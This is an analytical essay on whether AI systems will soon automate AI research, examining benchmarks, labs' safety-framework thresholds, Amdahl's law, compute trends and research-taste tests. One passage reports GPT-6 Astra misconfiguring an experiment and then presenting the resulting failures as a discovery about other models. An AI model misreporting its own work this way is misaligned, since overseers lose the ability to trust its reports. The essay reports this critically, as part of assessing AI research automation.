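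Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that also take a person several hours. That is three times its DAYJOB result, so task length can't explain differences like these. The amount of explanation in the request and the strictness of the marking can change a score more than two years of model progress might. An employer who wants a drop-in worker needs it to perform well with less explanation and stricter marking, because writing a 337-word brief for every task is already a large part of a manager's job.

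DAYJOB is unfair to the agents in one respect, because it tells them not to ask for clarification. A new employee who was unsure about the currency could ask.

### Twenty steps at 95% each

An agent can do well on nearly every part of a job and still fail at most of the jobs it attempts. For example, Udari Sehwag, who helped create the Remote Labor Index, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that nobody will pay for a window with the wrong dimensions, however attractive the design.

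Suppose a job has 20 necessary steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 steps, it falls to about 0.6%.

If an agent finds and repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm, its error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to 82%.

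| Share of errors repaired | Errors left per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that learned to check its work could go from failing most jobs to completing most of them without getting better at the individual steps. This is the best argument for expecting a drop-in worker to appear quite suddenly, and it fits Aschenbrenner's view, since checking one's work sounds like something a modest fix could teach. Checking also explains why people can do long jobs despite making mistakes all the time.

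Real errors aren't independent, however, and DAYJOB's results give a rough idea of how correlated they are. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 48 criteria would meet all of them 23% of the time and miss at most one 58% of the time. In healthcare, Opus 5.5 met all the criteria in a similar share of attempts, 24.7%, but missed at most one in only 37.8%. When it failed, it usually missed several criteria. Some tasks are harder than others, which would produce this pattern. Another likely cause is that one wrong assumption early on spoils everything built on it, and Finley and colleagues describe agents making this kind of mistake.

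Agents struggle to repair errors of this kind because everything after the first mistake looks consistent. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. More time to think would have helped only if Astra had checked its own setup.

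A separate checker can help, as the critic did on the Remote Labor Index, but it may share the worker's weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and set its threshold using older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, though it still rejected most of the bad work. An agent will also repair fewer errors than a checker finds, because an agent that can't model a ring properly still won't be able to after a critic points out the flaws.

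If Fable 5.2 completes 69.6% of simulated workdays and each day is independent, the same arithmetic gives it about a 16% chance of completing all five days of a week. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker has to finish projects that last several weeks, so at a similar rate it would almost certainly fail on some days. Whether it finishes the project depends on whether it can find its mistakes from earlier days.

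## What counts as an automated researcher

A drop-in worker that could finish month-long projects might still be unable to do AI research, though step 6 of Aschenbrenner's argument is that it could. How hard the job is depends on what it includes, and the people who forecast or build these systems use "researcher" to mean quite different things.

### From intern to researcher

Aschenbrenner's standard is a system that can do everything he or his friends do as AI researchers and engineers. In Situational Awareness, he tells readers to picture 100 million copies of Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, rather than 100 million "junior software engineer interns", which he expected to arrive earlier. He doesn't specify how much direction the system can be given. Human researchers have managers, so some direction seems compatible with doing the job.

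OpenAI has split the goal into two stages. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the first, a research intern, as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company reached that stage in September 2026, by its own measurements. The next stage, planned for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

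The definition depends heavily on the difference between "direction" and "supervision", which OpenAI doesn't explain. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher could set its own research questions. In October 2025, Altman described it more loosely as "a legitimate AI researcher", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI also promises to find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves AI. The company could therefore announce an automated researcher in 2028 while people still made the main decisions.

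The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they plan to take as models become more capable, have stricter definitions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic stresses that doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

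Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which would be shown by either a superhuman research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from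 a model that is superhuman at narrower things. It also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, though the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has a section on tests for the High level.

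In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a "superhuman coder" arrives before a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of AI research. The coder does the coding that this research requires, better and more cheaply than the best engineers, but doesn't choose what to research.

| Definition | Work covered | Human direction | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
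| Aschenbrenner | A researcher's or engineer's whole job | Not specified | Researchers at leading labs |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks, some lasting days | People set the tasks | A skilled researcher |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Research on deep learning and alignment | People supervise | Not specified |
| OpenAI's High level | Assistance to every researcher | Researchers direct it | A mid-career research engineer |
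| OpenAI's Critical level | All AI research and development | None needed | Superhuman, or five times the 2024 pace |
| Anthropic's replacement test | Everything its scientists and engineers do | None needed | The whole research staff, at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic's pace test | Any | Any | Double the normal rate of progress |
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | People choose the research | The best engineers |

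### Six phases of the work

American economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its nearest match to an AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost anything a programmer might do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over 60 tasks in six phases. The last column of the table compares the phases with Aschenbrenner's description of the job as a cycle of reading, ideas, experiments and interpretation.

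| Phase | What it includes | In Aschenbrenner's description? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | No |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Yes |
| Build | Code and datasets | Yes |
| Run | Training and testing models, looking after hardware | Partly |
| Analyse | Results, models and other people's work | Yes |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | No |

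The missing "decide" phase matters most. A lab with 50 promising ideas and enough computing power for five full-size tests has to choose which ones to test, and a bad choice can waste months. Aschenbrenner discusses the skill of choosing elsewhere in the chapter, but he leaves it out of the sentence where he calls the job "fairly straightforward".

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. An intern in OpenAI's sense would score roughly 3 or 4 on the tasks people give it. OpenAI's automated researcher could arguably qualify with a 4 on every task, but Anthropic's replacement test seems to require a 5 on every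 task that matters.

Not everything on the list matters. People write memos to share findings with one another, but AI systems may have better ways to do this. Epoch AI also allows that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. Such a system could fail much of the list and still make the lab's researchers unnecessary. Conversely, a system could score well on every task separately but be unable to keep five projects going at once with no clear measure of success, which is part of many senior researchers' jobs.

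### Who passes in the hard cases

A system could write all of a lab's code and do much of the work of running its experiments, but choose none of its projects. It could be a superhuman coder and might well meet OpenAI's definition of an intern, but it would fail Anthropic's replacement test because people would still have to do the scientists' work. Whether it meets Aschenbrenner's definition is less clear, because he often writes "researcher/engineer", and some engineers mostly write code. But his argument requires a system that can do the research too, because the feedback loop he describes depends on new ideas as well as code. A company with perfect automated engineers but no automated scientists would still have to wait for people to come up with those ideas.

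Another possible system makes real discoveries but needs a person to check each one. OpenAI could call this an automated researcher, since checking is a kind of supervision. Human researchers' results get checked too, and that doesn't mean they can't do their jobs. The time checking takes is what matters. If a person needs one day to check a discovery that would have taken a researcher 20 days to make, each checker can handle the output of 20 researchers. If checking takes as long as the original work, the system saves no labour.

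Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how far people could fall behind in reading the output of AI agents. Ten thousand agents producing 1,000 tokens a second each would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. Reviewers could rerun the final experiment and ignore the rest, but a short test can't settle every claim, including the claim that a new model is safe.

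The definitions also treat cost differently. A system that equals any researcher but costs 50 times as much to run meets Aschenbrenner's definition but not Anthropic's. Conversely, a lab could pass Anthropic's pace test with people involved in every project, if their tools made them fast enough. That lab would get much of what Aschenbrenner wants from an automated researcher without having one.

That is a point in favour of defining the milestone by pace. But a company can measure a faster pace only once it has begun, and would then have to work out how much of the speedup came from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

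### Why the job might be easy to automate

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that AI research is fully virtual. An AI researcher needs only a computer, sometimes a very large one, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Aschenbrenner also argues that many breakthroughs were simple. One of his examples is normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside a network to keep them in a convenient range), which takes a few lines of code once somebody has had the idea.

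The results are also easier to measure than in most jobs. Lermen notes that tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning give an automated researcher a score to improve. The strongest models solved about 20% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and over 85% by early 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add that AI companies have unmatched data on how they work and a strong commercial reason to automate it. No other industry has its most capable automation experts working alongside the people whose jobs they are trying to automate.

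This is a good argument that AI research will be among the first research jobs to be automated, but a weaker one that the job is easy. GPT-6 Astra had a clear score in Epoch AI's small experiment and still mistook its own token limit for a discovery about other models. The measurable part is also mainly research that makes models more capable. As Lermen points out, honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score. OpenAI's automated researcher is supposed to work on alignment too, so its job is harder than just making training cheaper.

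#### Choosing what to try

The most serious objection is that choosing an experiment is harder to learn than carrying it out. A model that writes a program can check in seconds whether it runs, and can practise millions of times. A lab that commits to a research direction may wait months for the result, makes few such decisions, and rarely learns what the rejected ideas would have achieved. The simplicity of past breakthroughs does little to answer this objection, since someone still had to pick them out from all the simple changes that do nothing.

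Researchers used to expect this division of work. Everyone interviewed for the 2024 paper *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* thought that automation over the next five years would concentrate on coding and debugging, not on coming up with hypotheses or analysing results.

Aschenbrenner replies that research judgement is learnable. An intern at a leading lab told him about repeatedly suggesting experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were predictable. The senior researcher had learned to predict them from years of trying things. A model could read every paper and the record of every experiment the lab had run, and could train on predicting the outcomes of millions more. The story supports his view that judgement comes from experience, which a lab could record. It also supports the other side, because the intern was good enough for a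 leading lab to hire and still lacked that judgement.

Some direct evidence now supports his reply. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some settings, at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worthwhile. They also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. So the order that the interviewees expected, with debugging first and judgement later, already looks too simple. Still, predicting which of two proposed ideas will work is easier than coming up with the better one, and deciding that a whole line of research is a dead end is harder still.

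#### Waiting for the computers

A million automated researchers might not have the computers to test their ideas. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury raised it by asking why, if more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to the leading models. An obvious answer is that academics don't have the computers either.

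Aschenbrenner replies that researchers can try ideas on small models and extrapolate. The first Transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, took only eight chips a few days to train. Once effective compute grows another 100,000-fold, he argues, a lab could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's size in a year. Colleagues at AI labs also agreed with him that most projects could use a third to a tenth of the computation if they avoided simple bugs and ran only the valuable experiments. His argument only requires automated researchers to use the same computers ten times as well, rather than a million times.

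Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce a runaway acceleration. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, no matter how quickly the researchers think.

But this objection is mostly about what automated researchers would achieve, and only indirectly about whether they could exist. Human researchers also have to wait for computers, and they are still researchers while they wait. Step 6 could be true even if research then sped up less than Aschenbrenner expects.

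#### Ten thousand high-schoolers

The school-age labels make it harder to claim that AI research is easy. If GPT-4 was as intelligent as a smart high-schooler, and AI research is mostly testing simple ideas, why couldn't a lab have 10,000 copies of GPT-4 do the research unsupervised?

Aschenbrenner could answer that GPT-4 was hobbled, or that "fairly straightforward" meant straightforward for an expert. A better reply is that adding more researchers doesn't make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises standard economic models of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford. Ten thousand high-schoolers who don't understand why a training run failed won't figure it out by working together. Copies of one model are at a further disadvantage because they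 tend to make the same mistakes.

This reply preserves the label but weakens Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration. He expects much of the acceleration to come from running 100 million copies. If extra copies can't make up for missing ability, they help only with the parts of the job that a single copy can already do, and people have to do the rest at the old speed.

### If 90% of the work took no time

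Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and AI makes 90 of them instant. The other 10 days stay as they were, so the team finishes in 10 days and works ten times as fast. Faster AI can't improve on this, because the automated part already takes no time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

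If AI instantly does 90% of the work in a 100-day project (p = 0.9), 10 days remain and the speed-up is 100/10, or 10. If AI does that 90% only ten times as fast, it takes 9 days, and the speed-up falls to 100/19, or 5.3. If AI does it instantly but people need five extra days to check the results, the speed-up is 100/15, or 6.7.

The shares are of researchers' time, not of the code a company says AI writes. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week, a system that writes all the code but does none of the other work, such as choosing projects, makes research at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

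Aschenbrenner accepts the principle, giving the example that after 70% of a job is automated, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck and limits the gain to a factor of 3.3. He therefore expects only modest acceleration until automation is complete, and allows a year or two to automate the last 10%. But 90% automation would be enough for the tenfold acceleration he forecasts, even if people always did the last 10%, provided the automated work took no time.

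Amdahl's law assumes that one kind of work can't replace another. In research it sometimes can. A lab short of good judgement can run 100 cheap experiments where a better team would have picked the right one. Tadepalli's model allows for this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is close to 0 if every task is indispensable and rises as tasks become easier to trade for one another. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then the most research the lab can produce, even with unlimited AI labour, is

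L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0 and α is 0.9, this equals 10L, the same tenfold limit as before. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.6.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace one another | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 22 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

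The large figures in the right-hand column are very sensitive to σ. At a σ of 0.3, the limit for 90% automation drops from 370 to 27. The column also assumes unlimited AI labour. With AI labour worth 100 researchers for every human one, the formula behind the table gives 68 times as much research at 90% automation, rather than 370. More research also doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easy ideas run out. Still, the last 10% might slow research down far less than Amdahl's law implies, if AI can find ways around it.

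### Whether the human share keeps shrinking

All of these figures hold the human share fixed. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss what will happen to that share. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very high levels of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, and the report describes four such pictures.

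In the "explosion" picture, the human share of research work keeps falling as each advance helps remove the next obstacle. AI might first make research 20% more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, the last three figures mean that people do 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the original work. In the "fizzle" picture, automation spreads in the same way, but ideas become so much harder to find that capabilities level off.

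In the other two pictures, people still do some of the research. In one, named after Amdahl's law, AI takes over coding and experiments but can't come up with new research programmes or operate data centres, and these tasks limit overall progress. In the other, the "expanding pie", AI takes over some tasks, but researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Research could then become very fast without ever being fully automated. This is a problem for Epoch AI's list, or any list, because scores on the listed tasks could keep rising while people moved on to work that the list leaves out.

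Tadepalli's model formalises the first camp's view. The human share never reaches zero in it, yet progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. This requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply and the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of AI labour and 3.45 doublings of the human limit. The 95% ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22 respectively. Progress took off in 49% of simulations.

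So a takeoff doesn't require the strictest standard, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calls "no-human-involved AI R&D". In 80% of the simulations, the supply of AI labour was a tighter constraint than the tasks left to people. This is some evidence against relying on the last 10% of tasks to keep progress slow. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also uses the length of software and research tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, and the second camp's main complaint is that such tasks are unusually easy to specify and mark.

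Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki, Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also conclude that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They call the evidence for this indirect and say that data are missing on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. They give the example of models in 2025 struggling to use a mouse and keyboard. The first camp could see this as a software problem that would soon go away, and the second as a sign of limited intelligence. The first camp's explanation has held up better in this case, since models can now win a video game by looking at the screen and clicking, though they still struggle with professional software. The second camp can reply that operating a computer was never the hard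 part of research.

The workshop report also ranks the work by level, from engineering up through running experiments and having ideas to setting a research strategy. In January 2026 its authors knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that good evidence about those levels may arrive only shortly before full automation. Until then, they suggest measuring how long models take to get from each level to the next, and tracking whether researchers whose old tasks have been automated keep finding new ones that AI can't do.

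## What the second jump has produced so far

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so nearly four-fifths of the time that Aschenbrenner allowed for the second jump has passed. Models have probably covered between half and four-fifths of the 5 orders of magnitude he expected. Some have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and in one test a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But no lab has announced a system that can do an AI researcher's whole job.

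### Adding up the inputs again

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) judged in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best models were then about half a "GPT-gap" above GPT-4, a full gap being the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Their growth rates give a similar answer. They estimate that training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. They also cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that tools, better prompting and other changes after the main training added another threefold a year. Together these make about 40-fold a year, or 3.2 OOMs in two years, which is a little under half of the roughly 7 OOMs they estimate for the first jump on the same basis.

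Public data from June 2025 also broadly matched Aschenbrenner's forecasts for investment, chip production and electricity. Training compute fit his forecast less closely. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was about a third of an OOM above his trendline, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an OOM below it.

Anthropic has since fallen much further below the trend line of half an OOM a year. Its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, so those models used less than 4.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, a gain of less than 0.7 OOMs. On the trend line, the leading models would by now use about 75 times as much.

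Better algorithms seem to have made up most of the difference. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over the 3.75 years since GPT-4's release, that compounds to roughly 830-fold (6^3.75), or 2.9 OOMs. Adding the 0.7 OOMs from extra compute gives a total of 3.6.

| Assumptions | OOMs from compute | OOMs from algorithms | Total since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's trendlines | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
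| 10²⁶ operations, efficiency up sixfold a year | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10²⁶ operations, efficiency up threefold a year | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, efficiency up sixfold a year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

On the sixfold figure, Aschenbrenner's total is almost exactly on schedule, although he expected compute to contribute as much as algorithms.

All of these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, and 10²⁶ could be 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs above it, based on Epoch AI's full range of estimates. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit, and many of the models used considerably less.

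Some training runs have been larger. Grok 3 used roughly 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 in early 2025, though Claude models trained with less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute have since far surpassed it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" Claude models needn't include the largest ones, and guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the last row of the table. Nesov also expects a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027. That would be about 70 times GPT-4's compute, close to Aschenbrenner's trendline. If the run goes ahead and efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the total will pass 5 OOMs before the end of 2027.

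Released models may also lag behind what the labs already have. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, and the one from November scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

#### Inferring the input from the output

The efficiency estimate is the least certain part of the calculation. Ho and colleagues infer it from benchmark results. If a model from 2024 has the same capability score as one from 2023 but needed a sixth of the computation, they conclude that algorithms became six times as efficient in between.

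This is a sensible way to measure efficiency, but it makes step 3 (equal growth in inputs brings equal gains in ability) hard to test. Suppose next year's models use the same amount of computation as this year's. If they turn out surprisingly good, the efficiency calculated from their scores will have grown surprisingly fast, and so will effective compute. If they disappoint, effective compute will have grown slowly. Growth in effective compute would match the gain in ability either way, because it is calculated from the models' scores.

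A lab could avoid the circle by training small models with an old method and a new one and comparing how much computation each method needs to predict text equally well. Researchers usually measure prediction by pretraining loss, which they calculate before the reinforcement learning stage. A lower loss means better prediction.

But loss doesn't track ability closely. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

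| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text, but o3 and o1 were more capable. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of these differences, and loss doesn't measure its effects.

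This makes it harder to estimate how far along the second jump is. Aschenbrenner would probably count o1's reasoning as unhobbling, which he left out of his 5 OOMs. An efficiency figure based on benchmark scores can include such gains, and if it does, 3.6 is too high to compare with his 5. The threefold figure comes from work on the main training stage alone, so 2.5 may be the fairer number, which would mean the jump is only half done.

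Ability may therefore have grown faster than his count of the inputs would suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by reasoning models.

### Three agent-days for every human day

When OpenAI announced in September that it had its research intern, it also published figures on how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

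The figure measures only how long agents run, so it doesn't show that they do three-quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, with several agents often running at once. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence is more informative. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions went to other people instead. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though they had much more computing power.

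OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose, including on harder tasks. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour spent fixing the work, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two. A manager who had to correct a new employee once in a day's work would usually be quite satisfied. Still, Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker has to go for weeks without much help, and more complex tasks are more likely to need intervention. These results support step 5 for well-defined tasks of up to a day or so, and for slightly longer ones if we accept OpenAI's claim about its intern.

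The results so far are less favourable to step 6. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Counting tokens exaggerates the gap between planning and the other phases, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take 100,000 lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

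#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

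The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both accounts could be true. AI's help might be essential to keeping progress steady as improvements become harder to find, which would make it a major factor even with no visible acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains since October, or been more upbeat in an interview than the company was in a report. The October findings are more informative because they include numbers. They support the claim that models can write code but weaken the claim that they can do it without supervision,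 so they count mainly against step 5.

#### More code at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures on code are the most dramatic. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* repeats several from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and a typical engineer there adds eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. On one task, speeding up a piece of low-level chip code, Claude's improvement rose from about threefold to 52-fold in under a year.

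Eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of an engineer's week, and every line still requires as much planning and checking as before, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. An eightfold rise therefore implies that each line now gets much less human attention, and perhaps that engineers write code for ideas they would once have skipped. Some of those ideas will be good, but probably a smaller share than before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this kind of model.

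*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from the spring of 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, but the speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. By the same arithmetic, we would expect this difference if engineering made up 35% to 45% of the work that limits progress. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are probably higher now, but in the spring they were far below the doubling in pace that Anthropic uses as one of its thresholds.

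Outsiders have had trouble assessing how close Anthropic is to its research thresholds. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

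In September, Anthropic proposed regular public reporting on how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it would give outside evaluators access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside readers therefore can't check most of this evidence, and the researchers who have seen it don't agree on a simple answer.

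### Better experiments for less computing power

The labs' own figures are mostly about code, but the most serious objection to step 6 was that models would lack a researcher's judgement about what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that judgement directly.

The test has eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent writes and runs it on a single graphics chip, and the model reads the report and decides what to do next. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the model being tested gains nothing from being a better programmer. The work ends when experiments have used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed.

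Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the problems, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. After 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, they worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem.

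The main measure compares how much computing time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus was probably better than the experts but may not have been twice as good. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its range extends below 1, so it may have been worse than the experts.

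This is the best evidence so far for step 6. Aschenbrenner argued that models could learn research judgement, and Opus has done so on these problems. The comparison was also demanding, because Opus's average over several attempts had to beat the best of two or more experts.

#### Two measures of the same progress

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

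A small improvement in results can be a large improvement in efficiency when the last few points take most of the time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 90 after 10 hours and 100 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 90 takes four times as long as the expert, so its efficiency is 0.25. A slightly better model that reaches 100 in 40 hours takes as long as the expert did, so its efficiency is 1. Its score is only 11% higher than the first model's, but its efficiency is four times as high.

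Neither measure is wrong. A lab short of computing power would care about the first, while one that wants the best possible model might care more about the second. But the two measures lead to very different forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an AI Futures Project model of AI progress, its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

#### When nobody keeps score

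Jaffe and Sherburn chose TasteVal's problems partly for their clear scores and quick feedback. They divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and TasteVal tests only the last two. All the experiments fit on one chip, so the test doesn't cover decisions about a leading lab's largest training runs.

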